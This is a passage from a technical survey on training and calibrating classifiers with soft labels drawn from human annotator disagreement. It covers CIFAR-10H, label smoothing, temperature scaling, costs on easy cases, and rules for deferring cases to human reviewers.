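Training moves each logit against its gradient. With the hard label, the cat logit rises a little and keeps rising every epoch, because the gradient would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which the softmax never produces. This causes the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described. With the human shares, the gradient on the cat logit is seven times as large and has the opposite sign, so model B's confidence falls. If each logit moved by the size of its gradient, one step would change the probabilities to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. In practice,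 training changes the logits only indirectly, through the weights. All photos share the same weights, so a classifier can learn to be unsure about a new blurred photo that nobody has labelled.

The loss doesn't have to include the human shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that training on one label drawn at random from an item's human label distribution gives the same gradient, on average, as training on the full distribution. For the blurred photo, the drawn label is "cat" 60% of the time, which gives a gradient of −0.05 on the cat logit. The other 40% of the time, the gradient is 0.95. The average is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.35, the same as with the full distribution.

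Majority voting erases human disagreement, but hard labels can preserve it across a dataset if a different, randomly chosen person labels each item. However, a large network can memorise a label that never changes. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew new labels in every epoch, the network's cross-entropy against the shares of people choosing each label was 0.50. It was 0.67, a worse match, when they drew new labels only every 50 epochs.

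### CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues had people label photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes (four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal). They chose it partly because each picture is only 32 pixels wide and 32 high. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs that their disagreement would be hard to measure. The team recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person sorted 200 pictures as quickly and accurately as possible, and occasionally saw an obvious picture as an attention check. Removing the 14 people who failed too many checks left 511,400 judgements. The job took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50, so the wages for the whole dataset, CIFAR-10H, came to a little under $3,900.

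The human labels covered the 10,000 pictures that researchers normally keep for testing, so Peterson and colleagues trained on these and tested on the 50,000 normally used for training. They trained each of eight network designs ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the 10,000 pictures each time. They did this once with the human shares as targets and once with the official hard labels.

Learning from human shares raised the networks' average accuracy slightly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant test set. That set contained animals and vehicles that fit the ten classes only loosely, with gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses. Cross-entropy improved more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant set. This was cross-entropy against the official labels, so the networks had become better at giving probability to the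 right answer, not just more like people. Most of the fall in confidence was on wrong answers.

These networks were trained on only 9,000 pictures each, and networks trained on so few are prone to overconfidence, so almost anything that softens the targets might have helped. In a second experiment, which was a better test, Peterson and colleagues first trained the networks on the 50,000 ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned them, which means they continued training them on the human-labelled pictures, using several kinds of target. One kind averaged the human shares over all the pictures in a class, so that every cat had the same soft label. Another was mixup, a standard technique that blends two pictures and blends their hard labels in the same proportion. The table gives average cross-entropies over the eight networks, and lower numbers are better.

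| Targets for fine-tuning | Against human shares | Against official labels | Against official labels, newly collected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Human shares, averaged by class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Human shares for each picture | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| One human label, redrawn each epoch | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Having shares for each individual picture clearly helps a classifier match people. On the newly collected pictures, though, class averages did about as well as individual shares. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from knowing which classes generally resemble each other, such as cats and dogs, and that knowledge is much cheaper to collect. On unseen pictures from the original collection, training on the official hard labels gave slightly better probabilities than training on human shares,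 although Peterson and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. The crowd also sometimes prefers a different class from the official label, so some of the gain from human shares may come from corrected labels rather than softer ones. Later work on handwritten digits separates the two effects.

Peterson and colleagues also attacked the fine-tuned networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the network's loss. After this attack, cross-entropy was roughly half as high in the networks trained on human shares as in those trained on hard labels. Accuracy was higher for five of the eight designs, lower for two and the same for one, and the largest gain was from 17% to 29%. A stronger attack, which repeats such changes many times, cut accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with human shares. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the more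 human-like networks take much more effort to attack successfully. That conclusion seems too strong, because 1% accuracy is still near-total failure. The lower cross-entropy probably means mostly that these networks are less confident in the wrong answers the attack produces.

### Asking fewer people for more

Most projects can't afford fifty labels per picture, and votes don't record how sure each person was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked each person for probabilities instead. Annotators chose the most likely class and said how likely it was. They could do the same for a second class, and they ticked any classes the picture definitely did not show. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers split the remaining 10% equally among the other classes that person had not ruled out. They averaged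 the results from about six people to get each picture's final soft label.

The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures, mostly ones that the earlier crowd had disagreed on. Collins and colleagues asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so the answers partly reflect each annotator's own doubt and partly their forecast of disagreement among other people, which CIFAR-10H also measures. The two sets of labels broadly agree on which pictures are hard, with a correlation of 0.60 between their entropies.

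Collins and colleagues then trained three network designs on about 7,000 pictures, of which only 900 had soft labels. Their main test measured the cross-entropy between each network's predictions and the share of people who chose each label, using 3,000 unseen CIFAR-10H pictures.

| Labels for the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
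| The same probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| Votes of about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Probabilities from about 6 people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six people who stated probabilities were thus nearly as useful as 51 who voted, hence the figure of 8.5 times fewer annotators. When the networks were trained on one person's label at a time instead of the average, the two datasets performed about equally, at 1.28 for the probabilities and 1.29 for the votes. With only one annotator per picture, stated probabilities have a clear advantage, because a single vote is just a hard label.

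Surprisingly, the completely flat labels in this table gave about 60% of the improvement in cross-entropy and essentially all of the improvement in calibration, even though they contain no information about what a picture shows. On hard pictures, much of the benefit evidently comes from not training the network to be certain. The flat labels still depended on people in one way, since human disagreement was used to choose most of these 900 pictures.

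Asking a few annotators for probabilities took more time in total than collecting votes from many. The median annotator took 32 seconds to state probabilities and 1.8 seconds to vote, so six people stating probabilities spent about 192 seconds on a picture, while 51 voters spent about 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear when measured this way. They also simulated a shorter questionnaire in which people name their two most likely classes but give no numbers. It would take an estimated 77 seconds per picture, and the cross-entropy was 1.30 instead of 1.28, a difference well within the margin of error. Asking what else a picture might show could therefore be a better use of annotators' time than asking for percentages. A hospital with few radiologists may still prefer the longer questions because they require fewer people, but it would still have to pay for the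 time those radiologists spend.

### Soft labels from other sources

Soft labels don't have to come from people. Label smoothing makes them from hard labels by taking a fixed share of the probability, $\varepsilon$, and spreading it equally over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{target} = (1 - \varepsilon) \times \text{hard label} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and three classes, a photo labeled "cat" gets a target of about 0.93 for cat and 0.03 each for dog and frog. The blurred photo and a perfectly clear one get the same target, in which dog and frog are equally likely. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends labels from several annotators over smoothing, despite the cost, because the classifier can learn from them what people find ambiguous.

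Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared these targets on CIFAR-10H. They trained a small network from scratch on 8,000 of its images, tested it on the other 2,000, and repeated this ten times.

| Training targets | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against human shares | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
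| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Human shares | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Label smoothing improved the cross-entropy because it made an overconfident network less confident. But the network's uncertainty then tracked human disagreement less well than it had with majority labels. Among these targets, only the human shares (the fraction of people who chose each label) improved this tracking. Mixup gave the highest accuracy, so a team that cares only about accuracy doesn't need human shares.

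Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the human distributions among the pictures, and accuracy fell to 12%. They conclude that each picture must keep its own distribution, but the shuffle can't really show this. It mixed up the classes too, giving pictures of cats the labels of trucks, and no network could learn from that. The class averages in the earlier fine-tuning experiment are a much fairer test of how much the individual distributions matter.

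Their results with fewer labels are more useful in practice. With five simulated labels per picture, averaging the labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.59, and drawing one of them in each epoch gave 0.56. Drawing one label at a time was better in all twelve comparisons, which used 5 to 50 labels per picture. No single comparison is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the consistency is some evidence that the method helps, and it requires nothing extra.

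Distillation takes its soft labels from another network, the teacher. If model B were the teacher, the target for the blurred photo would be 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Such targets show which classes the teacher tends to confuse, but people may not confuse the same ones. Peterson and colleagues averaged the predictions of all eight of their networks before any fine-tuning, which should give better soft labels than one network alone. The average had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the human shares, lower than that of any individual network but well above the 0.31 achieved by training on the shares themselves. Language models can now also label data in place of people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work by Kulmizev and others, who found that the label distributions of language models only partly reproduce human disagreement, with differences between models.

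Averaging people's labels loses information about who gave which label. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used models that estimate each item's true label together with each annotator's reliability. On the blurred photo, such a model would give less weight to someone who often clicks on the wrong class. This is a good way to estimate what the photo shows, but it doesn't measure how uncertain people are about it. Other models predict how each annotator would answer. They can distinguish a crowd with two confident camps from a crowd of people guessing, even when both split 50/50 and so produce the same soft label. These models need several labels per item and a record of who gave them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that most datasets have neither.

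### Adjusting the probabilities afterwards

Retraining a network takes a lot of computing and is sometimes impossible. Tao and colleagues leave the network as it is and adjust its probabilities, much as temperature scaling does, but they fit the adjustment to human label distributions. To explain why ordinary temperature scaling goes wrong, they start with contested items like the blurred photo. If the photo's label is "cat", lowering the temperature reduces the loss because it raises the probability model B gives to its correct answer, so the best temperature for this photo would be as close to zero as possible. With the human shares as the target, the loss is lowest at a temperature of about 3.2.

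The same happens on every contested item for which the classifier gives the majority label more probability than people do. Items on which the classifier is confidently wrong raise the temperature, so the fitted value is a compromise. Majority labels therefore produce a temperature too low to match people. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with human shares. Tao and colleagues also show that the remaining error should grow with disagreement if the classifier is about equally confident on contested and uncontested items. They found that pattern on three combinations of dataset and network.

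They propose several adjustments, which differ mainly in the human labels they need:

- If full distributions are available, the simplest choice is to fit one temperature to them. A more flexible version, Dirichlet-Soft, computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. With ten classes it has 110 adjustable numbers, so it can learn, for example, that people confuse cats with dogs more often than the network does.
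- If every item has a label from just one randomly chosen person, a temperature can be fitted to those labels.
- If only majority labels exist, the method measures how far the network's average probability for those labels falls short of 100%, and uses that shortfall as the $\varepsilon$ in label smoothing. It then fits a temperature to the smoothed labels.

The table gives the calibration errors for two networks, measured against labels drawn at random from the human distributions.

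| Adjustment | Human labels it needs | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Temperature | majority | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Dirichlet, fitted to majority labels | majority | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Temperature, smoothed labels | majority | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Temperature, one person's label per item | one | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Temperature, human shares | all | 1.5% | 3.2% |
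| Dirichlet-Soft | all | 1.3% | 2.6% |

The flexible Dirichlet method did slightly worse than a single temperature when both used majority labels, but better when both used the share of people who chose each label. This supports Tao and colleagues' main claim that the choice of target matters more than the flexibility of the adjustment.

One label per item is as good as fifty for fitting a temperature, because a temperature is a single number fitted to thousands of items at once, so chance differences in who labelled which item average out. A network with millions of weights can memorise those differences, as it did when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh left the drawn labels unchanged for 50 epochs. For a project with a small budget, the finding that one label per item is enough is probably the most useful in the paper, as long as nobody has replaced the individual labels with a consensus label.

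The method that needs no extra human labels is less reliable. It assumes that the network's average lack of confidence is close to people's average disagreement. This assumption was false for one network that classified photos of skin conditions. The method reduced that network's calibration error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while fitting a temperature to the full distributions reduced it to 7.1%.

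Tao and colleagues also simulated the human distributions in the skin experiments, generating nine artificial dermatologists per image from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions. Every melanoma image therefore had the same underlying distribution, however typical or strange it looked. These experiments can show that an adjustment fixes average confidence, but not whether it lowers confidence on the individual images that doctors find hard.

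This kind of adjustment cannot distinguish two photos to which the network gives the same logits, even if people disagree about one and not the other. Soft-label training can teach the network to tell them apart. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Tao and colleagues did not compare their methods with retraining. After the Dirichlet-Soft adjustment, their ResNet-50 had a cross-entropy of 0.27 against the human shares, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for the eight networks that Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned on human shares. The comparison is loose because the ResNet-50 had the advantage of earlier training on a much larger collection of photographs, but adjustment alone can evidently bring a good network quite close to people.

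### Text and larger models

Soft-label training also works on text, though the gains are smaller. Singh and colleagues used large pretrained models to turn each text or picture into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers.

| Task | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, human shares | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
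| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Politeness of texts | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Contested CIFAR-10H pictures | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Divergence fell by 32% for the pictures, 16% for politeness and 13% for ChaosNLI. These figures average about 20%, but the reported average is 32%. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the classifier's entropy and people's rose only from 0.13 to 0.28, so the classifier still missed most of the differences between contested and uncontested sentences.

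Researchers can skip the training and ask a large language model how people's answers would divide. Ni and colleagues tried this with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking a model what share of people would choose a label worked much better than asking it for a single answer ten times and counting the results. On strongly contested items, asking for the share gave the better match in 98% of comparisons.

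Ordinary chat models usually came closer to the human distribution when prompted to think step by step. But DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, did worse than ordinary models on contested items in 82% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with a single right answer makes a model less able to represent several defensible answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently, but the explanation would apply to any model with similar training.

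Developers can also train a language model directly on the human distributions. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) applies reward-based training to a model with 7 billion parameters, using ChaosNLI and two collections of emotional speech and text. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and add a small correction to the activations in one layer. They train this correction, which varies by item, on individual people's ratings. The method uses the kind of information that Moore and colleagues found in activations, from which they predicted human disagreement more accurately than from a model's outputs.

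Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human judgements, including ratings of summaries and chatbot answers. One model they tested was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's, which is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.83 when the two have no answer in common.

| Method | Average over 14 sets | ChaosNLI |
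|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Temperature, fitted to human shares | 0.476 | 0.220 |
| Dirichlet adjustment | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Correction to the activations | 0.352 | 0.198 |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting the outputs, and part of it probably has little to do with doubt about particular items. On one measure of summary quality, the Dirichlet adjustment cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209, while a temperature reached only 0.622. A method can achieve the larger drop by learning which ratings people give most often, which a temperature can't learn. The further drop from 0.377 to 0.352 is better evidence that the activations contain information about individual items that the outputs lack. Fine-tuning the model's weights on the human ratings brought it even closer to people, but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

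## What the training costs on easy cases

Soft labels bring a classifier closer to people mainly on contested cases. In many workloads most cases are easy, so even a small loss on those could outweigh the gain. For example, a classifier trained on soft labels might call a sharp photo of a cat a dog, even though everyone recognises it as a cat. It might still answer "cat", but with a confidence of 0.89 where ordinary training would have given 0.99. Or the system might send the photo to a person, who can only confirm the classifier's answer.

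The evidence for these three drawbacks is uneven. Experiments have shown that soft labels make classifiers less confident on cases that people agree about. They have not clearly shown that soft labels cause more errors on these cases, and the best-controlled experiment found slightly fewer. An experiment on hate speech found that soft labels led to many more handovers to people, but it did not count how many of the additional handovers were easy cases, so the claim that easy cases are handed over unnecessarily still rests on argument. All three drawbacks are side effects, whereas some developers deliberately give up accuracy to suit a human partner.

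### Easy for people, easy for the classifier

A case that people agree about can still be hard for a classifier. When Pavlovic and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits that every annotator had read the same way, the simplest network misread about 15% of them. Handing the misread digits to a person would be well worthwhile, since people can read them at a glance. But human labels don't train the network to be less confident about these digits, because the annotators all agreed on them.

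Training on human uncertainty can also lower a network's confidence on cases where it is more accurate than people. Suppose a network has learned a visual cue that people miss, and classifies 98% of a set of blurred photos correctly, while only 60% of people get each one right. If it is trained to match the share of people who chose each label, its confidence on these photos falls to about 0.60. A system that defers to people when confidence is below 0.8 would then pass all of them to people. Out of 1,000 photos, people would get about 600 right, while the network would have got 980. A count of easy cases would miss this loss, because people disagree about these photos and they would not be counted as easy.

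### Careless clicks and needless handovers

On cases that people find easy, careless labels are the most obvious source of trouble. Suppose annotators know what each clear photo shows but hit the wrong button 7% of the time. The right class then gets an average target of 0.93. That error rate is plausible, since ChaosNLI's annotators got about 8% of their hidden check items wrong even after screening. Soft labels keep these errors, nearly all of which a majority vote would remove.

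The classifier can't predict which clicks will be slips, so it learns the average and answers every photo with a confidence of 0.93. If the system defers below 0.95, all 1,000 photos go to a person. A classifier trained on majority labels, with a confidence of 0.99, would defer none. Suppose both classifiers get 995 photos right. Reviewers who never err would have to check all 1,000 photos to fix five mistakes. Reviewers who slip as often as the annotators did would get only 930 right, so deferring would increase the number of errors from 5 to 70.

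A lower threshold solves this particular problem. If the slips spread evenly over the other nine of ten classes, they change the targets exactly as label smoothing would with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.078. A confidence of 0.95 without slips becomes

$$(1 - 0.078) \times 0.95 + \frac{0.078}{10} \approx 0.88$$

with them, so a threshold of 0.88 restores the original decisions. A team that sets its threshold by trial on fresh cases would find roughly this value without knowing anything about slips. The damage lasts only if training also changes the order of the cases, so that some easy photos end up with less confidence than some of the classifier's mistakes. No threshold can then keep the easy photos and hand over the mistakes.

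### Doubt that spreads from contested cases

A classifier can lower its confidence on contested cases alone only if it can distinguish them from easy ones. Suppose there is a group of comments that the network cannot distinguish from one another, and people all agree on the label for 80% of them but split 60/40 on the rest. The loss is lowest when the network gives the majority label its average share across the group, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Confidence on the easy comments is then 0.08 too low, and confidence on the contested ones is still far above 0.60. A larger network, or one that started with better features, might distinguish the two kinds, so the drop in confidence on easy comments depends on what the network can learn.

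Something like this seems to have happened in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects. Soft labels brought the networks' predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments "at the expense of unanimous ones". The networks also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did, and they distinguished contested comments from unanimous ones poorly, only slightly better than a simple baseline built on word frequencies. The study is the most direct evidence of a cost on easy cases, but a worse fit to a unanimous comment doesn't have to mean a wrong answer. The network may only have given less probability to the label everyone chose.

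In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) argue on theoretical grounds that hard cases in the training data can make a classifier get easy cases wrong. They call this hard case bias, and define it as the share of easy test cases misclassified for this reason. In their model, all annotators agree on easy items, while on a hard item each tosses a coin, which may be biased. The hard items could, for example, lie in a band close to the boundary between two classes.

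1. Each hard item gets its label by the toss of a coin, so by luck one class may get noticeably more of these labels than the other.
2. A learner that minimises its training errors may then move the boundary to the far side of the band, to fit the luckier class.
3. The easy items trapped between the old boundary and the new one end up on the wrong side.

The imbalance in step 1 grows only with the square root of the number of items, so the share of easy items at risk shrinks as the dataset grows. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov calculate that with 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, a hard case bias of about 1% is still possible in the worst case. They also built a harsher example, using a simplified model of the voted perceptron, in which the bias does not shrink as the dataset grows. The voted perceptron, then common in language processing, is a learning method that shifts a straight boundary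 after each mistake.

The effect has also appeared in practice. In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) observed that a classifier that labeled text as semantically old or new did worse on easy cases when its training data included hard ones.

The theory is about contested items with hard labels, so none of this counts directly against soft labels. If anything, soft labels should help. With enough annotators, an item that divides people evenly gets a target close to 50/50, which largely removes the chance imbalance in hard labels. Soft labels can't help with the harsher kind of example, where the contested items consistently pull the boundary in one direction and it is too simple to bend around them. That pull would remain, because soft labels have the same average gradient as the randomly drawn hard labels that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh studied.

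### The relabelled digits

Pavlovic and colleagues ran the most careful test of these ideas. They took 3,045 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and 2,484 synthetic images in which a neural network had blended two digits. They chose images across the whole range of difficulty, so accuracy was much lower than usual for MNIST. Then 480 people labelled about 70 images each, an average of six people per image. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether an image might show each of the ten digits. The soft label averaged these answers over the annotators, with "unsure" counting half as much as "yes".

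Annotators were unanimous on 60% of the handwritten digits and 19% of the synthetic ones. The new majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the synthetic ones, so any improvement from training on the new data might come only from corrected labels. To control for this, the researchers also trained networks on the new majority as a hard label. The targets for these networks have the same top class as those for the soft-label networks and differ only in how the remaining probability is spread.

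The table gives accuracy, averaged over six training runs, on new images that all annotators agreed about. LeNet is a small network designed for images.

| Network | Handwritten, majority label | Handwritten, soft label | Synthetic, majority label | Synthetic, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 85.1% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 89.6% |
| Two hidden layers | 84.3% | 86.1% | 84.0% | 91.0% |
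| LeNet | 93.5% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 96.5% |

Soft labels did not lower accuracy on images that people agreed on in any of the six comparisons. The gains on handwritten digits are small enough that they could be due to chance. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, it holds about 275 handwritten digits that people agreed on, and LeNet classified only four or five more of them correctly with soft labels. A large loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not establish a gain.

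The control also shows how much of the improvement came from relabelling. On agreed synthetic digits, switching from the original labels to the new majority labels raised LeNet's accuracy from 77.7% to 92.5%, and softening the labels added another four points. Without the control, soft labels would have appeared to add nearly 19 points. On agreed handwritten digits, relabelling made almost no difference. The gain from softening was larger on the synthetic digits, where four fifths of the images were disputed. This is consistent with the idea that arbitrary majority labels on disputed images lower accuracy on easy ones, but the synthetic test set had only about 75 agreed images.

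LeNet's confidence did fall. The next table sets it beside the KL divergence from the human labels.

| Images | Divergence, majority label | Divergence, soft label | Confidence, majority label | Confidence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, agreed | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten, disputed | 1.661 | 0.669 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, agreed | 0.266 | 0.262 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
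| Synthetic, disputed | 0.905 | 0.479 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Confidence fell mostly on disputed images, as it should, but it also fell by 0.03 on agreed images in both collections. Peterson and colleagues had likewise found that networks trained on soft labels were slightly less confident when right. The divergence on agreed images hardly changed, so the harm was small. "Confidence" here means the average probability of the correct label over the last five epochs, measured on the training images, so the drop on new images could be larger or smaller.

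Slips in the labels of these agreed images can't explain the drop, because a unanimous image has a target of exactly 1 under both kinds of training. The doubt must have come from training on the disputed images, which changes weights that the network uses for all images. The effect of slips is harder to see in this design because one careless answer moves a clear digit into the disputed group. If six annotators each slipped 2% of the time, they would move about 11% of clear digits there. Pavlovic and colleagues found that the networks did better on some disputed images where an annotator had obviously erred than on truly ambiguous ones, which is reassuring, but they looked at only a handful of examples.

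The synthetic digits also come close to testing whether training on human uncertainty hurts a network that would otherwise be more accurate than people. On disputed images, LeNet matched the original synthetic labels 88% of the time after training on them, but only 59% of the time after training on human soft labels. Measured against the new human majority labels, the network trained on soft labels did better, at 65% to 56%. The 29-point drop on the original labels would show that human uncertainty made the network less accurate only if those labels were correct. They came from another network's guesses about a blend of two digits, so it is doubtful that the images had a right answer.

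The results for digits and Arabic comments seem to conflict, most likely because a network can more easily recognise which digits are disputed than which comments are. On new handwritten digits, soft labels cut LeNet's divergence by more than half on disputed images and left it about the same on agreed ones, which is possible only if the network can largely distinguish the two. Whether someone will find a comment sexist depends on context and on the reader, so the text may contain little that helps a network predict disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their results to language or medical images. They repeated part of the analysis on Collins and colleagues' soft-labelled photographs, where images that caused people little doubt still received high confidence.

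Other studies of accuracy give less evidence about easy cases. Singh and colleagues found no significant loss on any of their three tasks, but they did not separate agreed items from disputed ones. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that soft labels improved the fit to annotators' votes but lowered F1, a score that penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms. Its hard labels count an emotion as present if even one annotator chose it. A network that learns vote shares will give a low probability to an emotion that only one annotator chose, which F1 then counts as a miss. The lower F1 may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than any loss of skill.

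### Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

The more serious risk is that softer targets make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because a team can adjust its threshold if confidence merely falls evenly. Label smoothing has this effect. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) compares networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing used in training. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, a system that allowed at most 1% of accepted answers to be wrong could accept almost none from any network trained with smoothing, although smoothing slightly improved accuracy over all images. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the one trained with smoothing was highly confident.

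The gradient, which is the prediction minus the target, explains why. If the classifier's top answer has a true probability $\pi$ of being right, smoothing over $K$ classes adds an average downward push on its logit of

$$\varepsilon\left(\pi - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten classes and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the extra push is 0.09 for an answer that is certain to be right and 0.02 for one with a 30% chance, so smoothing holds down the scores of the answers most likely to be right the most. A network that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would still rank every case correctly. But real networks fit some cases badly, and a confident mistake on one of those can keep its high score. Xia and colleagues found that rescaling each case's logits after training largely repairs the ranking.

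Human soft labels should do less harm than smoothing every label evenly, because they change the labels of contested cases, where mistakes are more likely. A photo that every annotator calls a cat keeps the hard label "cat", while the label for the blurred photo moves 0.40 of the probability to other classes. Careless clicks have some of the same effect as even smoothing, so many of them in a dataset would cause some of the same harm.

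Soft labels did badly in the available test on real disagreement. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to detect hate speech, using comments labelled by one to five annotators each. They then measured how many of 3,200 test comments the model could decide alone at a required accuracy if it kept only those it was most confident about.

| Required accuracy | Share kept, majority label | Share kept, soft label |
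|---|---|---|
| 85% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| 95% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

At the strictest level, the soft-label model would send about 510 more comments to people. Its overall F1 was about the same and its expected calibration error was slightly better, so a team could not have seen the extra work from either score. The figures combine agreed and disputed comments, so some of the extra handovers may have been worth making.

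Part of the damage may come from how Khurana and colleagues built the targets. They put the vote counts through a softmax instead of dividing by the total, so three votes to none becomes a target of 0.95, and a single vote becomes 0.73, the same as a two-to-one split. Comments on which nobody disagreed therefore got softened targets too, much as in label smoothing, whereas plain vote shares would have kept those targets at 1.

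Khurana and colleagues then left the majority-label model unchanged and estimated the crowd's opinion separately. Their system abstains when the model's probabilities are far from that estimate. On 312 ChaosNLI items, with a required accuracy of 90%, the best versions answered about 36% of cases, compared with 8% when abstention was based on the model's own confidence. These versions had the advantage of learning from items with 100 labels each. On the hate speech comments, where labels were scarcer, the method did no better than using the model's confidence.

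## Handing cases to a person

A handover helps only if the person who receives the case is more likely to be right about it than the classifier is. The threshold rule, which defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below a fixed value, takes no account of that person. The comparison rule does. Let $h$ be the person's answer, $y$ the true class and $x$ everything the classifier can see, such as the pixels of a photo. As Nalisnick and colleagues explain, a system that aims to make as few errors as possible should defer exactly when

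$$\Pr(h = y \mid x) > \max_{k} \Pr(y = k \mid x)$$

The left side is the person's chance of being right about this case, and the right side is the chance that the most likely class is correct, which the classifier's confidence should estimate.

The two rules can disagree in either direction. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, a system hands a case at 0.60 to a person even if the only available reviewer is right half the time. It keeps a case at 0.85 even if a specialist would be right 98% of the time.

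### When people and the classifier share the same doubt

Suppose that model A has matched the human label distribution exactly and that the same distribution describes the truth, so 60% of photos like the blurred one really show cats, 30% show dogs and 10% show frogs. A reviewer from the same crowd gives the three answers in those proportions too. Suppose also that the reviewer has only the pixels to go on, so they are no more likely to answer "dog" when the animal really was a dog. Their chance of being right is then

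$$\sum_k p_k \times p_k = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

Model A always answers "cat" and is right 60% of the time. The reviewer does worse because they sometimes give a less likely answer.

The same holds for any distribution. No $p_k$ is larger than the largest one, so

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k \times \sum_k p_k = \max_k p_k$$

The two sides are equal only when all classes with nonzero probability are equally likely, as in a 50/50 split. Under these assumptions, handing a case to one member of the crowd never reduces errors and usually adds some. The table compares this with Muric and Minton's assumption that reviewers never err.

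| Split of labels and truth | Classifier right | Reviewer right | Effect of handover | Effect if reviewers never err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | +50 points |
| 75/25 | 75% | 62.5% | −12.5 points | +25 points |
| 95/5 | 95% | 90.5% | −4.5 points | +5 points |
| 60/30/10 | 60% | 46% | −14 points | +40 points |

The true labels may not be split the way people's answers are. If all the photos that look like this one show cats, model A's top answer is always right, even though its confidence is still 0.60. With a threshold of 0.8, the system hands every one of these photos to a person who is right 60% of the time, so 1,000 photos lead to 400 errors, while the classifier alone would have made none.

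The comparison rule does not fully solve this. If the system treats model A's 0.60 as its chance of being correct and correctly estimates the reviewer's chance at 0.60, the two are tied, and slightly overestimating the reviewer would send all 1,000 photos to the reviewer. The rule requires confidence calibrated to outcomes, which calibration to human labels does not provide when labels and outcomes differ.

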